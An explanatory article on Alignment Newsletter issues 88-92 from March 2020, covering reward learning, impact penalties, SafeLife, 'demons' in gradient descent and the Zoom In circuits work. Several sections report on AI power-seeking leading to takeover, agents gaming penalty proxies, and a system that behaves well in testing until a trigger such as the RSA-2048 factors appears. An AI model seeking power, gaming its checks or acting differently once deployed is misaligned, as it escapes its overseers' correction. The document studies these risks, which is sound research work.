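# The Alignment Newsletter in March 2020, the month of the circuits article and The Precipice

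## The newsletter and its issues from 27 February to 25 March 2020

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, while a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote most of it until the last issue in July 2022. Each issue listed recent papers, blog posts and podcasts, with summaries of most of them and usually a signed opinion from the summariser. Issues 88 to 92 went out between 27 February and 25 March 2020.

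The first issue had two recipients, Shah and a tester. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah estimated that even if most researchers in AI safety and AI policy had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of them. He looked at 25 random subscribers to find out who the rest were, but mostly could not tell why the ones he did not already know had subscribed. *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) gives 2,443 subscribers, so the March 2020 issues went to between 889 and 2,443 people. The EA Forum wiki entry *Alignment Newsletter* gives more than 2,600 for May 2022.

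It is harder to say how many people opened the March issues. The open rate was a little over 50% in 2019 and about 39% in 2021, but at the start of the pandemic it jumped between values under 20% and values over 40%, with none in between. Shah never found out why.

The newsletter wound down in 2022. Shah opened issue 172, in early July, by apologizing for a break of several months. He said he had been busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He hoped to continue at an irregular pace, but only issue 173 followed. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* dates that issue's audio edition to 21 July 2022.

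### Summaries, opinions and highlights

Each issue in March 2020 opened with one to four highlights, followed by shorter entries under headings such as technical alignment, strategy and policy, and other progress in AI. Shah kept summary and opinion strictly separate. He later said that he included in a summary only statements that the work's authors would accept. He left out side points he thought were wrong, but he reported central claims he doubted and usually put his disagreement in the opinion.

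Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued in 2019 that people who write papers believe in their own ideas, so a reader outside the subfield needs the view of someone who did not do the work. Sometimes readers got two such views, as in issue 91, which covered the researcher Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. He succeeded with 162, and had less success with papers that focused strongly on theory than with mostly empirical ones. Flo, who wrote the summary, and Shah offered different, untested explanations. Flo guessed that researchers have little reason to supply a theoretical justification for a method that already works robustly. Shah thought that most theory needs assumptions that do not quite hold, and that authors tend to report experiments in settings where the assumptions nearly hold, so a new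 setting is likely to break them.

Shah highlighted items that he thought would be good for alignment researchers in general to know about. This could exclude important work, such as his 2021 example of incremental progress on learning from human feedback, which could matter a great deal to the world without being worth every researcher's time. He warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work, since he chose items partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of the field, and other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set. In 2019 he said that readers might absorb ideas he repeated simply because everyone else was reading them too. He gave the example of his general opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on superintelligent AI. He did not worry much about this, because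 that picture remained common among researchers.

In 2019 each issue took Shah about 15 hours, more than he could keep up alone, and that summer the newsletter slipped to once a fortnight. Shah then recruited more summarisers. *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group where Shah worked, reports that by September there were eight active summarisers, all of whom could choose to be paid, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. The newsletter returned to a weekly schedule. In issues 89 to 92 Shah still wrote about two thirds of the summaries, and Asya Bergal, Matthew Barnett, and three contributors who signed as Nicholas, Flo and Zach wrote the rest. Robert Miles recorded the audio edition.

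The newsletter also got a new design in March 2020, meant to make the email look less like a wall of text. A reader of issue 91 pointed out that Gmail cut the message off partway through, and Shah replied that he hoped to have the problems fixed by the following week.

### The five issues

| Issue | Date in 2020 | Lead subject |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 27 February | What the economics of employers and their agents implies about AI risk |
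| 89 | about 4 March | A single formal account of the ways to learn a reward function from people |
| 90 | 11 March | Self-reinforcing patterns in imperfect search processes |
| 91 | about 18 March | Impact measures, which penalise an AI agent for side effects |
| 92 | 25 March | Contrastive predictive coding, a way to learn from unlabelled data |

Shah reposted every issue on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large AI safety readership. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading that forum, dates issue 88 to 27 February, issue 90 to 11 March and issue 92 to 25 March. The dates of issues 89 and 91 follow from the weekly schedule. In issue 89, Shah also mentions a summary "last week" of the paper on the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits. That summary was in issue 88, which supports dating issue 89 to the following week.

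Two works from the same weeks are missing from all five issues. A post of 8 March on GreaterWrong announced the publication of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's future. Two days later, a LessWrong user linked to "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits", an article published that day in the online journal Distill about the inner workings of image-recognition networks. Shah made the book the highlight of issue 93, on 1 April, but did not cover the circuits article until issue 111, in August. The running index in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) shows both works in the titles of those issues.

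The issues themselves received few comments on LessWrong. The same index shows none for issues 88 and 89, six for issue 90, ten for issue 91 and one for issue 92. People argued under the original posts instead. Daniel Filan's *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, one of the shorter entries in issue 92, drew 45 comments.

### Terms that the issues take for granted

Shah wrote for technical researchers and did not stop to explain the basics. The most basic is the neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns one list of numbers (the pixels of a photograph, say) into another (a score for each possible label). The chain has layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron holds a list of adjustable numbers, its weights. An entry in issue 92 of the Alignment Newsletter on SLIDE, an algorithm for faster training, gives the central step. Write $a_k$ for the list of numbers,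 or activations, at layer $k$, and $w_i$ for the weights of neuron $i$ in the next layer. The output of that neuron is then

$$a_{k+1,i} = w_i \cdot a_k,$$

which means multiplying each activation by the matching weight and adding up the results. In most networks a small non-linear adjustment follows, such as replacing negative results with zero. The sum is large when the weights are large and line up with the incoming activations, so one can think of a neuron as a detector for one pattern in the layer below.

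Nobody sets the weights by hand. A programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a procedure called gradient descent reduces it. The procedure starts from random weights, works out how the loss $L$ would respond to a tiny change in each one, and moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

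where $\eta$ is a small step size. Then it repeats, often millions of times. In issue 90 of the Alignment Newsletter Bergal passed on the picture of a ball rolling down a hill. The ball responds only to the slope directly beneath it, and it will roll past a steep drop that lies slightly to one side. Where it ends up therefore depends on the route as well as on the shape of the hill, and engineers can know the loss exactly without knowing what sort of network they will get.

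The loss is easy to define for labelled photographs because someone has supplied the right answers. An agent that acts over time, such as a robot or a game-playing program, usually has no such answers to learn from. Its designers instead write a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, and train it by reinforcement learning. The agent tries different actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that led to more reward. Bergal summarised a simple example in issue 91, a simulation called TanksWorld by Corban Rivera and colleagues. Tanks earn reward for destroying opponents and lose it for destroying allied or neutral tanks. Without that penalty, training would not discourage the agent from destroying a neutral tank that was in its way.

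Reinforcement learning was powerful by 2020 but brittle, and an experiment in the same issue shows one way it failed. William Fedus, Dibya Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must complete a long sequence of subtasks. When the agent's score stopped rising, they started a fresh copy from the point it had reached, and the copy reliably got further. Doubling the original agent's training and network size did not help nearly as much. The agent therefore probably stalled because updates for each new subtask damaged what the network had learned about earlier ones, rather than simply because it was too small or had trained too little. Shah found the evidence pretty strong, though he could not quite reconcile it with OpenAI Five, which had learned the many subtasks of the video game Dota 2 without obvious trouble.

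Separately, people often struggle to specify the correct reward function by hand, which is why researchers try to learn it from human behaviour. This is the starting point of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), the lead paper of issue 89. The alignment problem is wider than this. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, the post that led issue 88, describes it as how to get agents to try to do what we want them to do. The word "try" matters because a system that aims at the right thing and fails is merely incompetent. The worry is about a capable system that aims at something else, either because its reward function left out part of what people wanted or because training produced a network whose aims differ from the reward.

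### Large language models, stopped early

The last entry in issue 90 is a one-sentence summary, with no opinion from Shah, of *Train Large, Then Compress* by Zhuohan Li, Eric Wallace and colleagues. The paper examines how best to use a fixed amount of computing to train a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It deals with models that have the Transformer design, which nearly all language models now share. Li, Wallace and colleagues found that it is more efficient to train a very large model and stop well before convergence, the point at which further training hardly reduces the loss, than to train a smaller model to convergence. Each step takes more computing in a large model, but the loss falls fast enough per step to more than make up for it. The finished model is then compressed so that it takes less computing to run.

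This confirmed a finding in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI paper that Shah had covered in issue 87. The paper also estimated how to divide extra compute between model size and text. The compute $C$ for a training run is proportional to the number of weights $N$ (usually called parameters) times the amount of text $D$. If the best model size grows as $C^a$ and the best amount of text as $C^b$, then $a + b = 1$. The paper estimated $a = 0.74$ and $b = 0.26$, so with ten times the compute, one should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

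Those proportions turned out to be wrong, and Shah reported the correction in issue 173, the newsletter's last. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fixed a compute budget, trained models of several sizes on as much text as the budget allowed, fitted a parabola to their final losses and read off the size at its lowest point. Repeating this for other budgets gave $a = 0.49$, and two other methods gave 0.5 and 0.46. With ten times the compute, developers should therefore train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. To test the estimate, the team built Chinchilla, with a quarter of the 280 billion parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher model and four times the training text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of measures for the same training compute, according to My Podcast Data's copy of the issue. The advice to stop before convergence still held,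 but by the new estimate, developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used.

By late 2026 the strongest language models were working as agents and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

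## Learning what people want and limiting side effects

By 2020 researchers had many ways to learn a reward function from people instead of writing one by hand. A robot could watch someone do the task, ask which of two attempts was better, or treat a shove to its arm as a correction. In the lead paper of issue 89, Jeon and colleagues proposed reward-rational choice, a single account of these methods. The robot treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options and assumes the person chose roughly according to the reward function they have in mind.

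### One formula for demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch

The account needs an option set, a grounding function and a number, $\beta$. The option set $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the person could have done. Someone who compares two trajectories (a trajectory is everything the robot does from start to finish) has two options, both in plain view. Someone who demonstrates a task could have shown any trajectory at all, so the robot has to assume what the options were. The grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory. It is necessary because the reward function $r$ scores only what the robot does, and has no score for a spoken sentence or the press of a button. Finally, $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The probability that they choose $c^*$ is

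$$P(c^* \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))}.$$

When $\beta$ is zero the person chooses at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best option.

The off switch is an example of grounding. A person watching a robot can press the switch or leave it alone. Leaving it alone corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing it corresponds to the same trajectory up to that moment, after which the robot stands still. A press is therefore evidence that standing still earns more reward than carrying on, and the robot can use that evidence to avoid the same mistake later. According to Jeon and colleagues, nobody had previously spelled out how to learn a reward function from this signal.

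The robot learns by Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards whichever reward function made the observed choice more likely. Suppose it is considering only two reward functions and thinks them equally likely. Under the first, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0. Under the second, the values are the other way round. With $\beta = 1$, a person picks A with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$ if the first is correct and 0.27 if the second is. After seeing the person pick A, the robot's belief in the first reward function rises from 0.5 to

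$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.5}{0.73 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.5} \approx 0.73.$$

A second choice of A would raise it to 0.88. With $\beta = 5$, a single choice would have raised it above 0.99, so the result depends heavily on $\beta$, which the designer usually has to guess.

The formula also accounts for what the person could have done but did not. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. If different kinds of signal are independent given the reward function, the robot can combine them simply by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Two earlier papers had used that order without deriving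 it.

### When people choose badly

The main objection is that people make systematic errors, while the formula treats mistakes as random noise. As long as $\beta$ is above zero, it assumes the better option is always the more likely choice, so mistakes should cancel out over many observations. Suppose the person in the example really prefers A, but B looks better at a glance and they pick it seven times out of ten. After those ten choices, the robot assigns about 98% probability to the wrong reward function. With a lower $\beta$, it would still move toward the wrong function, but more slowly.

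Jeon and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. They also pointed out that a robot can go wrong by assuming the wrong option set.

This matters more now because developers use the two-option case to train language models. With $\beta = 1$ it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys the methods built on this model. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. The comparisons usually come from many people and leave out much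 of what influenced their choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. It includes differences between annotators, habits of thought that make someone's choices look irrational, and batches of data labelled by different criteria.

In the 2026 survey, Raheja and Pochhi credit Qin and colleagues with a result showing that more comparisons will not necessarily help. If annotators differ, pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the mix of preferences behind them, and Qin and colleagues found that identifying the mix requires rankings of three or more answers. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, exactly as it would if nobody cared which answer they got. Rankings of all three would distinguish the two cases, because B would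 always come in the middle in the first case.

A designer who cannot be sure that a learned reward function is right may want a safeguard that works even if the function is wrong. Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, was trying to build one.

### Impact as a change in what one can attain

Turner spent about 700 hours on *Reframing Impact*, an illustrated sequence of posts whose second and third parts were highlights of issue 91. The practical problem is that a factory owner can tell a robot to assemble widgets but cannot list everything it must avoid breaking. An impact measure is a penalty that discourages all large side effects at once, so that nobody has to write the list. It is hard to define "large", because a shattered vase scatters pieces all over a room and may still matter to no one.

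Turner's argument, as the Alignment Newsletter summarised it, goes roughly as follows:

1. An event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want.
2. Some events reduce that ability for almost any goal. An asteroid that destroys the Earth is bad for someone who wants people to flourish, and just as bad for someone who wants paperclips.
3. Some plans increase it for almost any goal, such as earning money, learning about the world or commanding a loyal army. When several agents need the same resources, one agent's gain is often another's loss.
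4. A capable agent with the wrong goal will therefore tend to take power from people, with catastrophic results.
5. If the agent has no incentive to gain power, it should have no incentive to cause a catastrophe, even if its goal is wrong. Designers should therefore penalise gains in power.

The fourth step is the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which Turner states as "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking ..." A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal one earns as much reward as possible. In the post *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner counts a reward function as aligned if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent cares more about the future, does what people want. Turner gives as exceptions a reward function that makes doing nothing the only optimal policy, which is unaligned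 but harmless, and one that rewards hurting people for its own sake, which would be catastrophic even without power-seeking incentives.

Shah called the case for the conjecture intuitive but "certainly not ironclad", but it was still his favourite part of the sequence. He thought researchers should mainly try to prevent an AI system from causing a catastrophe "intentionally", without promising that it would never have an accident, and the conjecture made that idea more precise.

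The step from the conjecture to the penalty is less secure than it looks. One reader of the sequence compared it to saying that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, which is true but doesn't mean they would survive if they had oxygen. Similarly, even if power-seeking is the usual cause of catastrophe, an agent with no incentive to seek power could still cause one in another way. Turner meant the stronger claim that, for any goal that is not itself evil, a catastrophic optimal policy is catastrophic because of power-seeking. The reader worried that people would accept the weaker claim and then draw conclusions that only the stronger one supports.

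Turner gave the conjecture at the end of the sequence a 70% chance of being true and, if it is true, gave an idealised version of the penalty an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply about a 60% chance that the whole argument works, though nobody knew how to build the idealised penalty exactly.

### The formula for attainable utility preservation

The version that Turner could build is attainable utility preservation (AUP). Its designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. At each step the agent loses reward if its action changes how well it could pursue them:

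$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $n$ is the number of auxiliary reward functions. $Q_i^*(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could get under auxiliary function $i$ if it took action $a$ now. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

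In an invented example, an office robot has a parcel to deliver, a vase in its way, and a master key within reach that would open a shortcut. The example has two auxiliary reward functions.

| Action | Ordinary reward | $Q_1^*$ | $Q_2^*$ | Average change | Total, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total, $\lambda = 1$ | Total, $\lambda = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
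| Go around the vase | 9 | 20 | 11 | 0.5 | 8.95 | 8.5 | −6 |
| Knock the vase over | 10 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 9.6 | 6 | −110 |
| Take the master key | 11 | 30 | 24 | 11 | 9.9 | 0 | −319 |

When the penalty $\lambda$ is tiny, the robot takes the key. At $\lambda = 1$ it goes around the vase, although nobody specified that vases matter, and at $\lambda = 30$ it does nothing.

Turner later suggested penalising only increases in what the agent could attain, since the conjecture is about gaining power. In the example, at $\lambda = 1$, a robot penalised this way would leave the key alone but knock over the vase, because breaking things only lowers its auxiliary scores. Turner also suggested measuring the increase for the agent's main goal, since an agent might game the auxiliary ones.

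### SafeLife

Researchers had tried impact measures only in hypothetical cases and in tiny grid worlds with a few dozen possible situations. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offered a harder test, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. In Conway's game, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. These rules can turn a small disturbance into a large one. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns three points for each live cell it adds in a blue area, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit.

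Many levels also contain green patterns, which have no effect on the agent's reward. A safe agent would leave them alone, but its designers must not train it on the green cells directly, because the test is whether it avoids damage it wasn't trained to avoid. To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the green cells at the end of a level with how they would have been if the agent had done nothing. A score of zero means no disturbance. Shah particularly liked that the side effects arise from simple rules instead of being coded in one by one.

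Agents with ordinary training were competent at the task but careless about side effects. On levels where they had to build patterns, they scored 0.48 out of a possible 1 for the task and 0.35 for side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley then penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. A moderate penalty reduced side effects to 0.21 but also lowered task performance to 0.42.

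The simple penalty failed badly in levels that change on their own. When the agent had to remove patterns near spawners, which create new yellow cells at random, even a mild penalty raised disruption of the yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells to bring the level closer to its starting state. On levels where the agent only had to reach the exit past moving patterns, a small penalty cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

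AUP did better, at least on some tasks. Issue 91 mentioned the first results, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave the full set in June in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used a single auxiliary reward function, which they did not design by hand. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a small network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward before training on the task with the penalty. The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm without a penalty.

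| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the unpenalised level |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% of the unpenalised level | 39% |

AUP's result with spawners is the most impressive, because the simple penalty for changing the starting state usually left the agent with no reward there. On two of the static tasks, the simple penalty produced fewer side effects than AUP but also lowered the reward. AUP reduced side effects without lowering the reward on three of the four tasks, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that an agent must do worse at its task to behave more safely. Turner and colleagues guessed that AUP's penalty might be helping the agent learn, but they did not establish how.

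In a separate set of runs on the first task in the table, AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%, and results varied with the levels that the program generated. Side effects also tended to increase as the agents trained on more levels. Using four or eight auxiliary functions made the results worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues because adding more had helped in the small grid worlds. At high values of $\lambda$ the agent stopped moving, like the robot in the invented example. These experiments also did not test AUP against an agent that was particularly skilled at finding loopholes in the penalty.

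### Whether the penalty would hold for a capable agent

In issue 91, Shah doubted that the AUP formula would do what the argument for it requires, because it measures a proxy for power. How well an agent could pursue a few auxiliary goals is normally a reasonable guide to how powerful it is, but a capable agent rewarded for keeping the penalty low may find ways to gain power without raising the penalty. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, showed that the penalty can fail when an agent builds another agent. Flo, who summarised Armstrong's post for the newsletter, still found the conjecture plausible but concluded that researchers should measure power from people's point of view instead of the agent's.

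Shah also saw a problem in applying Turner's definition of impact, a change in an agent's beliefs about what it can attain, to an optimal agent. In a predictable world, such an agent already knows everything that will happen, so its beliefs never change and there is nothing to penalise. The designer can use proxies, which the agent may game, or can measure power against the beliefs of a less intelligent agent, but then the measure makes no use of what the AI system understands about the world.

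Comparing each action with doing nothing also causes problems. Wainwright and Eckersley gave the example of an AI driving a car that concludes the least disruptive action is to let go of the wheel.

Other people questioned how useful a successful impact measure would be. Turner had invited such doubts in a LessWrong discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. One reply was that if AUP prevents only catastrophes, an AI system that relies on it is not safe for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget. People would have to reserve it for work that reduces the risk of human extinction, where smaller accidents might be worth accepting. The robot that leaves the key and breaks the vase has this problem. Turner's own list of doubts included competition, which gives developers a reason to skip any safety measure that takes time or computing power.

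Turner was more optimistic about the formula than Shah was, but valued AUP mainly for "deconfusion", or helping researchers think clearly about impact and power. Turner's later research continued in this direction. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan introduced it as a way to analyse the ideas behind stories of AI takeover, and so to judge how likely such takeovers are and how to prevent them. By then Turner and colleagues had proved theorems about when optimal agents seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raised five challenges to such theorems, including Turner's. While finishing *Reframing Impact*, Turner had already acknowledged that the theorems cover only optimal agents that can observe their whole environment, unlike real agents.

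In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner still gives AUP a modest practical purpose. Turner asks whether people who have not fully solved alignment could at least build capable agents that have a limited effect on the world and do not seek power on their own. Turner's evidence that AUP makes agents more conservative still came from grid worlds and the Game of Life.

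## What training produces inside a network

An impact measure such as AUP changes the reward an agent receives, but training may still produce a network whose aims differ from that reward. John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), the lead post of issue 90, describes one way this could happen. It pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill, then adds bumps to the hill.

### Demons on a bumpy hill

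Sometimes two bumps push the ball in different directions, and it follows one of them. A bump that steers the ball strongly, and away from other bumps, tends to keep steering it. Over time the bumps along the ball's path become high, winding walls, and the ball barely descends. A path that descends slowly has an advantage because it leaves height for a sharp drop away from a competing wall. Wentworth calls such a self-reinforcing pattern a demon.

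One of Wentworth's real examples is a gene that makes its carriers father mostly sons. Evolution generally favours genes that help an organism reproduce, but a gene can also spread by biasing which genes get passed on. This one can spread until the species dies out for lack of females. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that a shortage of females should favour parents who have daughters. He then found that the gene can still spread if it is on the Y chromosome, which only sons inherit.

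One reader complained that the story of the ball didn't explain why demons start weak and grow stronger. Wentworth admitted to having no good mathematical description. Nine days after the post, a LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil published a small working example, "Tessellating Hills", which Asya Bergal summarised in the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter. It uses gradient descent, with some random noise, to minimise the loss

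$$L(x) = -x_0 + \epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j \, s_j(x).$$

The first term is the intended objective, which the search satisfies by increasing $x_0$. The second term adds the hills. Each $s_j$ is a repeating pattern made of five random sine waves, and it gets stronger as $x_j$ moves away from zero. Suppose a ridge in pattern 7 diverts some of the movement along $x_0$ into $x_7$. If that increases $x_7$, the ridge grows and diverts the search even more.

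DaemonicSigil set $\epsilon$ to 0.0025 and started all the coordinates at zero. For about 2,500 steps $x_0$ rose steadily while the others wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself, and the other coordinates moved rapidly. After about 4,000 steps the search was stuck in a valley, and $x_0$ stopped rising. The slope along $x_0$ shows why this is possible:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_0} = -1 + \epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_0}.$$

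At the start, the sum is zero and the slope is −1, so the search moves forward. Once the sum reaches 400, the hills cancel the intended objective completely.

It is less clear that patterns competed with each other in this experiment. A reader got similar behaviour with only one pattern, and suspected that the search got caught on the first ridge at an angle to its path. DaemonicSigil agreed that the model was contrived and gave little evidence of how common demons are. Neither post includes an example from a trained neural network.

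Readers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, also asked Wentworth how demons differed from ordinary local minima, places where every small step leads uphill. Wentworth answered that their shapes need not differ in any important way, but that the search reaches them differently. A ball can fall into the first minimum it meets, whereas a demon forms when one bump outcompetes others. This requires a landscape where a bump that steers the ball now is likely to keep steering it later, so Wentworth thought demons would not arise on a surface of pure noise. Ngo still objected that a self-reinforcing loop is not necessarily an optimiser, and Wentworth did not know which landscapes would produce an optimiser. Another reader pointed out that a training program, unlike a living thing, can always go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again.

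Bergal compared demons with another worry, the inner optimisers described in the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization". An inner optimiser is a trained network that searches for ways to achieve an aim, which may differ from the one it was trained on. It may arise because searching is the best way to do well in many different environments. Demons arise from a flaw in the training process, so they can appear even where searching has no advantage, and they may not search for anything. Bergal therefore thought that demons could be a problem even on a narrow task.

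There is some evidence that the route training takes affects where real networks end up, mostly through chance events early on. Issue 92 covered work by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, who trained copies of image classifiers on the same data in different orders. On harder tasks, blending the weights of two copies raised the error if they had separated at the start of training, but not if they had separated later, even long before training converged. These results do not show that any pattern reinforced itself.

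### Learning from decoys

Designers can also influence what a network learns by choosing its loss. Issue 92 led with a 2018 paper in which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues proposed contrastive predictive coding, a way to learn from unlabelled sequences such as text. Given "I sat on the", the network must pick the true next word, "chair", from a set that also contains decoys drawn at random from the data. To do this well, its internal summary $z$ must record that someone sat down, but it can omit anything the decoys share with the true answer, such as a background colour that never changes in a video. The ideal network scores each candidate $x$ by $p(x \mid z)/p(x)$, which is how much more likely the summary makes it. With $N$ candidates and an average loss of $L$, the mutual information between the summary and the future (how much knowing one reveals about the other) is at least $\log N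 - L$, so reducing the loss raises this lower bound. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the results depend a lot on how one chooses the decoys. Shah liked the paper for its simple intuition and strong results.

### Zoom In

A low loss reveals little about how a network does its task. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, tried to find out by examining individual neurons and weights in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. They made three claims about neural networks:

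1. Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a weighted sum of its neurons, and is often just one neuron. People can study and understand features rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

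Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

The best evidence for the first claim comes from curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that each respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle. When Olah and colleagues adjusted an image to make one of these neurons respond as strongly as possible, they got curves. The photographs and artificial images that excited it most also contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started. These tests don't rule out a rare second kind of image that also excites the neuron, but they are much stronger evidence than a few suggestive photographs.

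They also found unexpected features, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. These detectors seem to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

The curve detectors also support the second claim. Each one takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up in the right places. The weights from simpler detectors for the opposite angle are negative. Olah and colleagues tested this explanation by setting all the weights by hand to match it, and their version behaved much like the original.

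A larger circuit, spread over four layers, recognises dog heads. It has one pathway for left-facing heads and another for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either. The network could have used a cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had found this one instead. They had not yet tested their explanation by editing the circuit's weights, but planned to do so in a later article.

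Some neurons were much harder to explain. One responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has to consider 25 possible connections for a single weight.

The circuits article's explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading some of them over several neurons. In InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

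In an invented example of superposition, neuron A outputs 1 for a dog facing left, neuron B outputs 1 for a dog facing right, and both output 1 for a car. A later neuron can add A and B, subtract 1 and replace negative results with zero. It then outputs 1 for a car and 0 for a single dog, so two neurons have stored three features. The scheme fails if a photograph contains two dogs facing opposite ways, because the later neuron would output 1, as it does for a car. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

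The evidence for universality was weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 and three other kinds of image classifier, but had not systematically compared whole circuits. They thought circuits research could continue without universality, though researchers would then have to study each important network almost from scratch.

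An experiment can disprove a claim about a circuit. Someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, so a failed prediction means the explanation is wrong. Olah and colleagues thought this made circuits a good foundation for studying neural networks, although each claim covers only a tiny part of a network's behaviour.

### Checking a network before releasing it

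Daniel Filan, a PhD student at CHAI, wanted developers to understand a system's mechanisms before deployment, well enough to tell whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan argued that tests in simulation cannot cover everything an advanced system will meet after release. For example, nobody in 2020 knew the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number, so no developer could include them in training. A system could behave well until it saw those factors, then behave differently.

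Shah agreed that more people should analyse neural networks, but doubted that the research would reduce risk in this way. He pointed out in issue 92 that the Clarity team, Olah's group at OpenAI, had spent years on one image classifier. He guessed that the effort needed to understand a network would grow faster than its size, especially once networks became better than people at their tasks.

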